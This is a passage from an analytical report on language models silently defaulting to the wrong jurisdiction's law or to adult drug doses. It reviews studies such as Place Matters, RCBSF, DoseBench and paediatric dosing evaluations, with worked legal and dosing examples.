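| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

The overall failure rate was 9.1% without search and 13.1% with it. A model that can search still has to decide which country's rules to look up. An English query without a place name may well return mostly American pages, although Ceron and colleagues did not test this explanation.

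They report that search had a significant effect only for Gemini, where it reduced US bias. But their statistical test checked only for a decrease in the failure rate, so it could not have detected an increase. Claude's failure rate roughly doubled with search, and GPT-5.4's more than tripled on analytical questions. If the judge's labels are right, increases this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

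The judge's labels are the weak point, because when two of the researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand to check them, they agreed less on US bias than on any other fault. Their kappa for US bias was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they had discussed their disagreements, compared with 0.79 for all the faults together. In one of their examples, a user asked whether government agencies hire appraisal trainees, and the reply listed US bodies such as the IRS. This is hard to label because the question names no country, but the job title is arguably an American cue.

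GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the final human labels on 83% of 31 replies, a sample so small that its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 93%. That uncertainty matters when measured failure rates are around 10%, because a judge that wrongly failed one in ten acceptable replies would produce a 10% failure rate for a model that never assumed US law.

The paper also appears to contain reporting mistakes. For GPT-5.4-mini, the main text gives the same overall scores that the appendix lists for Qwen3.6-27B, a rejected judge. The two judges' scores for US bias are also identical on every measure, which is possible but odd.

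Comparisons between models, or between search and no search, are safer than the absolute rates if the judge's mistakes are equally common on both sides, because they then partly cancel out. The mistake rates may differ, though, since replies written with search may mention more agencies, which gives the judge more chances to flag an error. The judge also comes from the same company as GPT-5.4, which had the lowest failure rate in three of the four columns.

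WildSeek's rates can't be compared with Wang and Suresh's. Many of its questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have little to do with any country's rules, which lowers the average. Its test also doesn't account for where the user lived, so some of the replies marked as failures may have been right for the person who asked.

### An early test by a law clinic

Chatbots have defaulted to US law for about as long as they have been public. For *ChatGPT, I have a Legal Question?* (2024), Ryan and Hardie picked six common problems from queries to the Open University's free legal advice clinic in the UK. Both are lawyers who supervise cases there. During 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard one question about each problem, without naming a country.

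Of the 24 first answers, 21% relied on the wrong country's law, usually US law, 42% were too generic to be useful, 25% were legally wrong, and 13% were correct.

Ryan and Hardie asked three of the questions in May and the other three in October. Around half of the answers defaulted to American law in May, and this was less common in October. The October questions were about different problems, and one mentioned a payment of £500, so the improvement that Ryan and Hardie report may be due as much to the questions as to the chatbots.

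ChatGPT 4 got the highest overall score for legal accuracy, but it began with American law on all three of the May questions. The older ChatGPT 3.5 gave general advice instead. Three questions are too few to show that better models assume one country's law more readily, though a model that can correctly state more specific rules would plausibly do so more often.

When the chatbots did answer about Britain, they made a subtler version of the same mistake. In five of its six answers, ChatGPT 4 referred to "the law of the UK", although Scotland has its own law on matters such as divorce.

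### Reported cases in Canada and the UK

The Canadian tax case that Wang and Suresh cite appears to be real, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*, in which three accountants each describe a client's problem. Only one of the problems involves the wrong country's law. Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, recalls a business owner who was convinced that a certain tax strategy would work. The client showed him the prompt and the reply, which was clearly about US tax rules. Lewis caught the mistake before the client acted on it.

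This account comes from a named professional who saw the conversation. But the article doesn't identify the chatbot or the strategy, or quote the prompt, so readers can't tell whether the client had mentioned Canada. If the client had, this was an overridden-fact error rather than a missing-fact error. The article credits Dext, a bookkeeping software company, as its source and ends by promoting Dext's AI product for accountants.

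Dext also surveyed 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers, and 76% said their clients used public AI tools for tax advice. According to The Logic, only 7% had never come across a mistake by such a tool. Neither figure shows how many of the mistakes involved another country's rules.

Canadian employment lawyers report a similar problem among clients who used ChatGPT to draft employment contracts from templates meant for other provinces or countries (Canada Employment Human Rights Law, *When Clients Use ChatGPT for Legal Advice*, 2025). They give no details of individual cases.

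The evidence from the UK is weaker still. Wang and Suresh cite a guide by the company Yerty, which warns that general chatbots bring foreign law into British employment disputes and miss tribunal deadlines. As they describe it, the guide doesn't report a particular case. In City AM's *Inaccurate AI submissions strain overloaded Employment Tribunal*, Ailie Murray, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, describes AI-drafted claims that are invalid or don't fit the employee's circumstances, but she doesn't attribute them to American law. The clearest British examples are still the answers that Ryan and Hardie collected, which no real client relied on.

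### How the wrong country's law could lose a claim

In one of Ryan and Hardie's questions, a worker who had lost her job because she was pregnant asked whether she could challenge the dismissal. ChatGPT 4, Bing and Bard all began with American law, and Bing suggested speaking to an "attorney" and filing a lawsuit.

Suppose an employer in England dismissed this worker on 8 August 2025. She asks a chatbot how long she has to act, and it gives her the basic 180-day time limit for a federal discrimination charge in the United States. She concludes that she has until 4 February 2026.

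In England at the time, a claim for unfair dismissal had to reach an employment tribunal within three months, plus an extension for early conciliation, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr J Shiri v West Berkshire Council*. Early conciliation is an attempt to settle the dispute through ACAS, the official conciliation service, which a worker has to contact before making a claim. This worker's three months end on 7 November 2025. If she files on 12 January 2026, she meets the American deadline by about three weeks but misses the English one by more than two months.

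These dates match those in *John Everatt v The Perfect Pint Limited*, an Employment Tribunals case in which the time limit expired on 7 November 2025 and the claimant filed on 12 January 2026. Early conciliation did not extend his deadline because he had started it too late.

A tribunal can hear a late claim for unfair dismissal only if the worker proves that it was not "reasonably practicable" to file on time. Working Families' *Summary Note on Case Law on Extension of Time for Submitting ET1s* (2026) lists cases in which ignorance of the deadline did or did not excuse a late claim. In one, the employer's head of payroll had told an employee that she had six months to claim instead of three, and the tribunal accepted that she was not at fault for believing it. A 20-year-old who knew nothing about tribunals was also excused, but a teacher who had not known that claiming was possible was not.

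A worker misled by a chatbot could compare herself to the employee who was misinformed about the deadline. The employer could reply that she relied on a chatbot, not on its payroll department, and that she could easily have checked. None of the listed cases settles the point.

She might still be able to claim discrimination, because dismissing someone for being pregnant can be discriminatory and tribunals can accept a late discrimination claim if they consider it "just and equitable". In the Employment Tribunals' *Ms Carter v Virtus Holdco Limited* (2025), the judge dismissed a late claim for unfair dismissal but allowed late discrimination claims to go ahead. Claimants without such a claim can lose their whole case, as happened in the Employment Tribunals' *Phillippa Moulson v AB Autocare Limited* (2026).

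The link between the chatbot and the late claim is hypothetical in this example, but the chatbot may well have been able to give the right deadline. When Ryan and Hardie asked ChatGPT 4 whether any English law covered the pregnant worker's problem, its answer included the three-month limit for claims and the advice to contact ACAS first.

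## Do models follow the governing law they are given?

When a prompt names the city where a legal problem arose, models seem to mostly cite that place's law, but they often misstate it. A contract can also name its governing law, and in at least one case an AI system added a clause to a contract governed by German law that only makes sense under common law, the legal tradition of England and the United States.

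### What a choice-of-law clause decides

The law named in a choice-of-law clause governs how a court interprets and enforces the contract. A separate forum clause names the court that hears disputes, which can be in a different country. If a contract specifies German law and the courts of Vienna, an Austrian judge will apply German contract law but follow Austrian procedure. A model that answers under Austrian contract law because of the words "courts of Vienna" has treated the forum clause as a choice of law.

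Some rules apply whatever the contract says. In the European Union (except Denmark), the Rome I Regulation lets the parties choose any country's law, but with limits:

- Consumers keep the mandatory protections of their home country if the business directs its activities there (Article 6).
- Employees keep the mandatory protections of the law that would apply without the clause, usually that of the country where they work (Article 8).
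- If everything else about a contract is connected to one country, choosing foreign law doesn't displace that country's mandatory rules (Article 3(3)).
- A court can always apply rules that its own country regards as crucial to the public interest, such as export bans (Article 9).

In the United States, each state has its own rules on which law applies. Many states follow section 187 of the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a court applies the law the parties chose to any point they could have settled in the contract itself. On other points, it rejects the chosen law if the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal and they had no other reasonable basis for choosing it. It also rejects the chosen law on those points if applying it would violate a fundamental policy of a state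 that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would otherwise apply.

A model can also err by applying a state's law just because the contract names it. Suppose a Texas employer hires a salesperson who lives and works in California, under a contract that chooses Texas law and bans her from joining a competitor for a year after she leaves. Texas enforces many reasonable bans of this kind, but California treats nearly all of them as void, and a California court would very probably refuse to enforce this one. Section 925 of California's Labor Code also lets her void the choice-of-law clause, unless her own lawyer helped negotiate it.

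### A German seller and a French buyer

A company in Stuttgart sells packaging machines to a company in Lyon. They choose German law and the Stuttgart courts, and Article 3 of Rome I makes their choice of law valid. A person or model that drafts from common patterns could still make two mistakes.

The first is to add a recital of *consideration*. Under common law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in exchange, so American contracts often include the phrase "for good and valuable consideration". German law has no such requirement, and an offer and a matching acceptance are enough under sections 145 and following of the German Civil Code.

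In a sale of machines, the recital of consideration is unnecessary and usually harmless, but it could cause harm if someone relied on it. Suppose the Stuttgart company promises to give away a machine, and the contract recites one euro as consideration. The recipient may think this makes the promise binding. But a German court would probably still treat the promise as one of a gift, which section 518 of the Civil Code requires a notary to record.

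The other mistake is to overlook the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods. Germany and France have both joined it, and under Article 1 it applies automatically to sales between businesses in two member countries. Article 6 lets the parties exclude it, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice does not normally treat a bare choice of German law as an exclusion, because the convention is part of German law. Unless the parties add something like "excluding the UN sales convention", the Civil Code covers only what the convention leaves open, such as whether a contract term is valid.

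Suppose a machine breaks down because a part from another supplier had a hidden defect that the Stuttgart company could not have discovered, and the Lyon company loses €40,000 in profit. Under section 280 of the Civil Code, a seller can avoid paying damages by proving that it was not at fault. Articles 45 and 74 of the convention make the seller liable for foreseeable losses even if it was not at fault. Article 79 makes a narrow exception for obstacles beyond the seller's control, but a supplier's defective part usually doesn't qualify. A model that applied the Civil Code instead of the convention could answer that the seller owes nothing when it probably owes €40,000.

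This would be an overridden-fact error. The contract identifies a French buyer and a German seller, but the model would have answered as if both were German.

### A consideration clause in a German contract

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RCBSF*, report a real case of the consideration mistake. The RCBSF system revises contracts using several language-model agents. One agent lists the risks in a contract and suggests a fix for each, another rewrites the text, and a third checks the result. When the system received a contract under German law, the first agent suggested adding, "to ensure validity", a clause stating that consideration had been exchanged, and the system inserted it.

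Xu and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate a weakness. They give neither the full contract nor a count of similar failures. The main version of their system also runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Chat, a small model from 2024.

The paper attributes the mistake to training on mostly American contracts, and names two collections, CUAD and MAUD. This explanation is plausible but untested. It also fits poorly with the method the paper describes, which used CUAD to tune settings such as the weight of each kind of risk, not to train the model.

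Their main result, that the system resolved 84.21% of the risks in its test contracts, reveals little about governing law. Most of the 711 contracts came from the United States and other common-law countries. ChatGPT first rewrote them under seven standard headings, none for governing law. They then prompted the model to list each contract's risks but leave out "generic 'Governing Law' preferences". GPT-5 judged whether each revision had dealt with the listed risks, so an unnecessary clause would not have lowered this score.

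Other imported wording could do more damage than a recital. In a revision that Xu and colleagues present as a success, the system capped a service provider's total liability at 12 months' fees, with no exception for deliberate harm. Section 276 of the German Civil Code forbids parties to exclude liability in advance for intentional breaches, so this cap would not be fully enforceable in a contract under German law. The example doesn't mention a governing law, so the cap was not necessarily a mistake. But similar caps are common in American contracts, and a model could easily copy one into a German contract.

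### What do models put in a contract's gaps?

If a contract has no choice-of-law clause, a model asked to draft the clause has to guess which law to name. For a large American company, New York is a reasonable guess. In *The Flight to New York* (2009), Eisenberg and Miller examined nearly 2,900 contracts that US public companies had disclosed in 2002. About 46% chose New York law and about 15% chose Delaware law. One reason may be that New York lets parties to most contracts worth at least $250,000 choose its law even if the deal has no connection to the state.

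A model that always wrote "New York" would still be wrong for more than half of these contracts. The figures are also old and cover only major contracts of listed companies, so they can't be used to infer which law governs the sale from Stuttgart to Lyon. If that contract had no choice-of-law clause, a German court would apply the law of the seller's country under Article 4 of Rome I.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well models guess missing contract terms in general. They took real contracts, hid a term, and described a dispute that depended on it. Models and people chose among four possible outcomes. On three contracts from court files, six models chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 55% for members of the public and 59% for lawyers. The models chose correctly 87% of the time on 119 contracts from company filings, most of them from 2026.

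Most of the hidden terms were ordinary, which partly explains the models' overall score. Arbel and Hoffman used a model to classify each of the 119 terms by whether it matched the usual market or legal default. The six models were right 93.6% of the time on terms that matched and 59.8% on terms that did not. Together with the overall score, these rates imply that only about 20 of the terms were unusual. Arbel and Hoffman call the classification suggestive, because experts might disagree about which terms are unusual.

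All six models failed on the same five contracts, and in each the hidden term reversed a usual default. One was a licence that let the licensee sublicense to anyone without the owner's consent. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer.

The models did use the rest of the contract. When Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the title, their accuracy on the three court-file contracts fell from 88% to 68%, but the whole drop came from one contract, a musician's booking agreement with unusual terms. On the other two, the models did at least as well without the text. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, and Arbel and Hoffman describe the models as "excessively obstinate".

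One contract shows how a prominent term can mislead a model. The question was what price a manufacturer could charge for bottles it had made but its customer then refused to take. The hidden clause allowed either the current market price or the cost of materials plus storage. The model answered correctly in none of the 84 runs that reached this question. In 81 of them, it chose the ordinary contract price, which appears in the first section of the contract.

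A wrong guess about a hidden term is a missing-fact error if the model doesn't disclose that it is guessing. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts use model predictions of such terms as evidence, which the other side can challenge. They also suggest that parties could agree on a model in advance, in a "Choice of Model" clause. A judge who asks for a prediction knows that it is one, but someone who asks for a finished contract may not notice that the model chose the governing law.

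The results combine many kinds of terms, so they don't show how well models handle governing law specifically. A paired test could measure this by changing a contract's governing law from New York to Germany and checking whether a model drops the consideration recital and mentions the UN convention. Neither Arbel and Hoffman nor Xu and colleagues made this comparison.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

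Location, rather than a contract clause, often determines which law applies to a tenant or an employee. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested how well models know the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 problems from posts on a Reddit legal advice forum, with 25 each on housing, employment and family, and 25 on crime and traffic. They removed clues to the original location, such as "DMV", and set every problem in all three cities. The models therefore faced the same practical problems under each city's law, which makes the error rates easier to compare.

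The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all versions from late 2024. Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision that supported the answer, and summarise it. They ran each prompt ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the real provisions. The lawyers recorded a minor error if a summary was right in most essential respects, and a major error if it was not.

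| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, if the model cited a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, excludes responses stating that no written law applied. Curran and colleagues include these in the total but don't count them as errors. This lowers Gemini's error rate the most, because it gave such responses to 25% of prompts, compared with 3% for GPT-4o and under 1% for Claude. Gemini's overall error rate was 53%, close to GPT-4o's 52% and Claude's 56%. Among responses that did cite a law, Gemini's error rate was 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

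Many of the minor errors would not harm a user. For example, one response about a deposit in Los Angeles correctly gave the 21-day deadline but cited paragraph (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). Major errors are a better guide to harm, and they varied more between cities. GPT-4o made major errors in 13% of responses for Los Angeles, 40% for London and 38% for Sydney.

Curran and colleagues suggest that models may handle Californian law better because more has been written about it. California has about 39 million people, while New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, has about 8 million. The Sydney results offer some support: models made errors 39% of the time when they cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, and in all 32 cases when they cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in New South Wales.

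The way each place organises its law could also matter. Four Californian codes account for 57% of the citations for Los Angeles, while London's four most-cited statutes account for 25%. A few large codes may be easier for a model to learn than dozens of separate acts. The study wasn't designed to test either explanation.

### Foreign law or simply wrong law?

Models had higher error rates for London and Sydney, but their citations suggest that they were not applying American law there. The four most-cited laws for each city were all local, and only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist. When given a Sydney question about what happens to a criminal case if the defendant flees, a model cited a real New South Wales provision but wrongly summarised it as a power to issue an arrest warrant. The provision lets offenders apply to a court after losing parole or a similar order.

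The summaries could still have contained foreign rules. If a model had attached a Californian deadline to a New South Wales section number, the lawyers would have recorded an error without noting where the deadline came from. Most of the errors seem to come from poor knowledge of local law, but the study can't show how many involved foreign rules. The cause matters because reminding a model that the user is in Sydney won't help if it doesn't know New South Wales law.

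Responses that a model repeated word for word were more reliable. Curran and colleagues grouped responses by how many times they appeared in ten samples, from once to ten times, and compared the groups' error rates. The rank correlation between agreement and the error rate was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major ones. A value of −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every increase in agreement. These correlations are between group averages, so they exaggerate how well agreement predicts whether a single response is right. For GPT-4o alone, the correlation for all errors was weaker, at −0.60.

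Every prompt in this test named the city. Without that, semantic collapse could make agreement misleading.

### Taiwan and mainland China

Taiwan and mainland China share a language but have different legal systems, so Taiwan is a good place to check whether models apply another jurisdiction's law. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on Taiwanese legal exams and criminal cases, but did not check whether wrong answers came from mainland law.

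In the criminal cases, the models had to cite the provisions that applied, and nearly all their citations were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the closed models, with 5.7% of its citations correct. Another 24.1% were to provisions that do not exist, and 70.2% were to real provisions that did not apply. The 70.2% could include mainland provisions, but Chen and colleagues don't break it down by country.

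Another of their tests bears on whether a model chooses which country's law to apply based on the user's language. They translated the 2024 multiple-choice exam questions into simplified Chinese and gave them to GPT-4o, and its overall accuracy stayed about the same. If the simplified script had regularly made the model switch to mainland Chinese law, its accuracy should have fallen.

It did fall on some regulations specific to Taiwan, but the translation had also replaced formal legal terms with everyday ones, which could explain the drop. Wang and Suresh removed clues to the place from their prompts, but exam questions can contain them. For example, one question about an inheritance gives the amounts in New Taiwan dollars.

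A model can also apply an outdated version of the right country's law. Chen and colleagues describe LawShift, a 2025 benchmark based on changes to China's criminal code. Leading models tested on it kept relying on old legal concepts after the provisions had changed.

### Questions that involve several jurisdictions

Some legal questions need the law of more than one place. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 questions on US law without knowing whether each answer came from ChatGPT, one of three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) or a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

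Fourteen questions involved more than one jurisdiction, and the average score on these was 14 points lower than on the others. ChatGPT was the only participant whose average score did not fall.

With only 14 questions, a single failure can noticeably change the average. Counsel Stack timed out on a question that required a survey of all 50 states. If it would otherwise have earned its usual score of about 78% on that question, the timeout lowered its average by five to six points.

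The lower scores don't show that the products applied the wrong state's law. Each prompt named the jurisdictions to search, so the products did not have to work out which law applied. In the 50-state survey, Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source, while ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct answers with weak sources.

Naming the jurisdiction doesn't prevent other silent defaults. One question was whether California law allows a buyer to cancel a deal or claim triple damages "if a sponsor sells through an unlicensed broker". The lawyers understood that this was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if the question were about real estate.

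Vals AI accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction in one question and noticed too late to run it again, so it left the question out of the results. The lawyers and three of the four AI products had spotted the mistake and answered under the correct law. They were right to do so, but a product that switches jurisdictions needs to tell the user, who may have named an unusual jurisdiction on purpose.

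## Do models give adult doses for children?

Nobody appears to have measured how often language models give an adult dose for a child. Most studies of models and children's medicines tell the model that the patient is a child, and some also supply the dosing rule. There is better evidence of a related problem, which is that models often answer dosing questions when the user has left out something the right dose depends on.

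### Why a child's dose is not a scaled-down adult dose

Doctors usually work out a child's dose from body weight or surface area, but Tibbetts (2025), in *Overview of Drug Treatment in Children*, warns against assuming that a 7 kg child needs a tenth of what a 70 kg adult needs. How the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes a drug changes with age. Newborns have immature livers and kidneys and clear many drugs slowly, so they may need smaller doses or longer gaps between them. Toddlers clear some drugs faster for their weight than adults do, so they need more of those drugs per kilogram.

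Scaling an adult dose by weight works well for paracetamol. An adult dose of 1,000 mg in a 70 kg person is about 14 mg/kg, close to the children's rule of 15 mg/kg. The same method fails for amoxicillin, an antibiotic. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way to review the failures of clinical AI, gives 80–90 mg/kg a day for a child with a middle-ear infection. For a four-year-old weighing 17 kg, that is 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day, about the same as a common adult dose of 500 mg three times a day (1,500 mg). Scaling that adult dose down by weight would give the child only 364 mg a day, about a quarter of the amount needed.

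Young children should not take some drugs at any dose. Tibbetts notes that children have died after taking over-the-counter cough and cold medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not recommend these products for children under 2, and manufacturers advise on the label against giving them to children under 4. A model that scaled the adult dose by weight would give a plausible dose of a medicine the child should not take.

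Official child doses are also missing for many drugs. Between 2007 and 2014, the FDA approved 114 new drugs and new uses on condition that the makers did further studies in children. By the end of 2017, the makers had completed only about a third of those studies. If a drug's label has no dose for children, most writing about its dosage will be about adults, which could teach a model to default to the adult dose. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article on legal liability, claims that clinical data about children are under-represented in models' training text, but does not measure this.

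### Paracetamol for a small child and a large teenager

The New Zealand rule quoted at the start of the report can be written as a formula:

single dose = the smaller of 15 mg × weight in kg and 1,000 mg

For the 10 kg child, this gives 150 mg. One adult dose of 1,000 mg would exceed the child's daily limit of 600 mg.

At 15 mg/kg, the dose reaches the 1,000 mg maximum when a child weighs about 67 kg. For a teenager who weighs 80 kg, the calculation gives 1,200 mg, so the right dose is 1,000 mg. The US label for Extra Strength Tylenol also sets 1,000 mg as the adult dose, according to *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026). A model that answers "1,200 mg" has treated the patient as a child but assumed a child of ordinary size. One dose that is 200 mg too high would be unlikely to hurt a healthy teenager, but the daily limit has the same problem, because 60 mg/kg comes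 to 4,800 mg and the general adult maximum is 4,000 mg.

Models sometimes overlook a single-dose maximum. Kousar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The model approved this because the total stayed within 4,000 mg a day. The person asking counts as an adult in the benchmark, but the same oversight would also lead a model to approve the teenager's 1,200 mg dose.

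Parents usually measure liquid medicine by volume, so a model can also assume the medicine's strength. Paracetamol syrup for children commonly contains 120 mg or 250 mg per 5 ml in the UK, and 160 mg per 5 ml in the United States. The 10 kg child's 150 mg dose is therefore 6.25 ml, 3 ml or about 4.7 ml, respectively. An answer of "5 ml" that doesn't name the strength could mean anything from 120 mg to 250 mg.

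### Recognising the child, choosing the rule and doing the sum

To answer the parent, a model has to recognise that the patient is a child, choose the right dosing rule, and do the arithmetic. Studies often report one accuracy figure for all three steps. The size of a wrong dose can help show which step went wrong, as these answers for a 10 kg child illustrate.

| Dose given by mouth | Likely mistake |
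|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | Treating the patient as an adult |
| 600 mg | Giving the daily maximum as a single dose |
| 75 mg | Using the limit for paracetamol given into a vein |
| 1,500 mg or 15 mg | Misplacing the decimal point |

Only the first mistake is an adult default. A study that counts all four as "wrong dose" can't show how common it is.

### A comparison with 101 nurses

Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine questions to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to three models. They did this between June and August 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Claude scored 100%, the nurses averaged 93%, and Llama 3 8B scored about 67%, with no marks on three of the nine questions. (The abstract calls the Claude model 3.0, but the table of results calls it 3.5.)

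In one question, a doctor has ordered 10 mg/kg of the painkiller dipyrone for a child who weighs 10 kg. The bottle holds 50 ml and contains 1.25 g per 5 ml. The child needs 10 × 10 = 100 mg, and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 ml, regardless of the bottle's size.

The question identifies the patient as a child and gives the weight, the 10 mg/kg dosing rule and the drug's strength. The prompt also instructed every model to calculate a paediatric dose from "the provided weight, age, and drug guidelines", so only the arithmetic was left. A model could have a strong tendency to give adult doses and still get full marks, because the calculation doesn't use the adult dose of dipyrone. A test for an adult default would have to leave out the 10 mg/kg rule and, preferably, the statement that the calculation is for a child.

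Nine questions are also too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that got one in five such questions wrong would have a 13% chance of answering all nine correctly. The models are more than two years old, and Llama 3 8B was small even in 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Can models spot errors in children's prescriptions?

*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (2025) reports the *sensitivity* (the share of real errors caught) and *specificity* (the share of correct prescriptions passed) of four chatbots. Pharmacists and children's specialists, mostly in Jordan, wrote 60 short cases about children and put one medication error in each of 30. They asked each chatbot, in English and in Arabic, whether each case contained an error and what it was. If a chatbot flagged the wrong thing in a case with an error, they counted the error as missed.

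These are the results from the first of two runs in August 2025:

| Chatbot | Sensitivity, English | Specificity, English | Sensitivity, Arabic | Specificity, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 96.7% | 76.7% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 70.0% |

(The paper's overall counts for Gemini in English don't add up, so the figures for Gemini here come from its results for each body system.)

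The chatbots caught most of the errors but also raised many false alarms. If 10 of every 100 prescriptions contained an error, Copilot would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 21 of the 90 correct ones, based on its results in English. Roughly two in three of its alarms would be false. In one test case, a 3-year-old weighing 14 kg correctly received 150 mg of the antibiotic clindamycin every eight hours. Five of the eight responses, from four chatbots in two languages, failed to recognise the prescription as correct.

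The 30 errors comprised 12 wrong doses, 8 wrong frequencies and 10 wrong drugs. The paper reports results by body system and language but not by type of error, so the sensitivity for wrong doses is unknown. It would be useful to know whether any of the 12 was an adult dose given to a small child and, if so, how many chatbots detected it.

Small differences between the chatbots mean little. With 30 errors, a measured sensitivity of 90% is compatible with a true value from about 74% to 97%. Microsoft had also upgraded Copilot to GPT-5 that month, so the top two rows may partly show results from the same model. When the researchers repeated the English test two weeks later, Copilot gave the same result on 90% of the cases and Gemini on 70%, according to *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*.

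This test is harder than the nurses' questions because it required knowledge of the right rule. But the prompt described each case as paediatric, and the cases were deliberately complete and tidy. Checking a prescription is also different from writing one. A model may flag a wrong dose when told to look for errors, but still suggest that dose when a parent asks a quick question. Su and Cardie found a similar gap with ambiguous questions. Models could often identify the ambiguity but rarely responded by asking for clarification.

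### What happens when a dosing question leaves something out

Some of the clearest evidence on missing facts and children's doses concerns insulin. Rapid-acting insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for several hours, so a second dose given too soon can push it dangerously low. For *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 questions from imaginary caregivers of children aged 2 to 17 with type 1 diabetes. Each question gave a high blood sugar reading and asked what to do right away, but didn't mention when the child had last had insulin.

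Healey and colleagues counted an answer as a potential safety failure if it recommended insulin immediately without properly warning that earlier insulin might still be working. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of potential failures, at 34% of answers. The rate was 98% for ChatGPT's public chat interface, which they tested on 50 randomly chosen questions. Potential failures became very rare in all four models that they tested with questions mentioning a recent insulin dose or meal.

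These models used information about earlier insulin that was still active when they had it. When they didn't, they neither asked for it nor warned that it mattered, and silently assumed that no earlier insulin was still active. If a child did have active insulin, the result would be a missing-fact error. The models were told throughout that the patient was a child, so none of this is evidence of an adult default.

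The labels seem reliable. GPT-5.5 assigned them, and they closely matched a human reviewer's on a sample of answers (kappa 0.94). The questions were simulated, though. Many families have a care plan that sets how often they may give insulin, and some would follow it whatever a chatbot told them.

Kousar and colleagues tested whether models notice missing facts in questions about adult dosing. Their benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Models had to answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". The right answer to 42 questions was "ambiguous", usually because a decisive fact was missing. For example, one person asked about taking another 500 mg without saying when they took the first. Models correctly answered "ambiguous" to between 7% (Mistral-7B) and 79% (GPT-5.6-terra) of these questions. The prompt told them to choose "ambiguous" if they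 would otherwise have to make unsupported assumptions, so they may well notice less in an ordinary chat. But Kousar and colleagues switched off reasoning in the two newest models, which might do better with it.

When the prompt included a sheet of facts from the drug labels, all eight models became more accurate overall, but six of them recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 69% of them without the sheet and 33% with it. Including official dosing rules may make a question look complete when it isn't. If so, tests that supply the rule, as the nurse comparison did, could make models look safer than they are with an ordinary user.

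DoseBench leaves out children's doses, and its annotators assumed "an otherwise healthy adult" unless the question indicated otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for people asking whether they can take another tablet themselves. But if the right answer for an adult is yes, a model that replies "it depends on the patient's age" gets no credit. Training a model to score well on such a test could teach it to assume the patient is an adult.

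### The search for an adult default

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* describes one case that is fairly close to giving a child an adult dose. A doctor gave Claude Opus 4.7 the details of a 4-year-old boy with an ear infection, including his weight of 17 kg. The model recommended "amoxicillin at standard dosing" for 10 days, which isn't an adult dose but doesn't specify an amount. The model had the boy's weight but left the doctor to choose the dosing rule and calculate the dose.

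The word "standard" could also mislead a doctor. American doctors often call 40–45 mg/kg a day the standard dose of amoxicillin and 80–90 mg/kg the high dose, so a doctor who took the advice literally could prescribe half of what the framework expects. The case illustrates how to fill in a reporting form, so even if the exchange is genuine, it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

The expected answer also assumes American dosing, although the prompt names no country and uses the British spelling "paediatric". In England, national guidance for a 4-year-old with this infection is 250 mg three times a day, or 750 mg a day, about half the American amount. A model that confidently gave the 80–90 mg/kg dose would pass this review but could still be wrong for the doctor who asked.

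Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, gave 28 models paired tests of a kind that could reveal an adult default. But only four of the 183 questions written for these tests contrast a child with an adult, and Hou and colleagues excluded them from their comparison of different kinds of patient information because there were too few. Those four are also about whether a drug is unsuitable for the patient, not the size of a dose.

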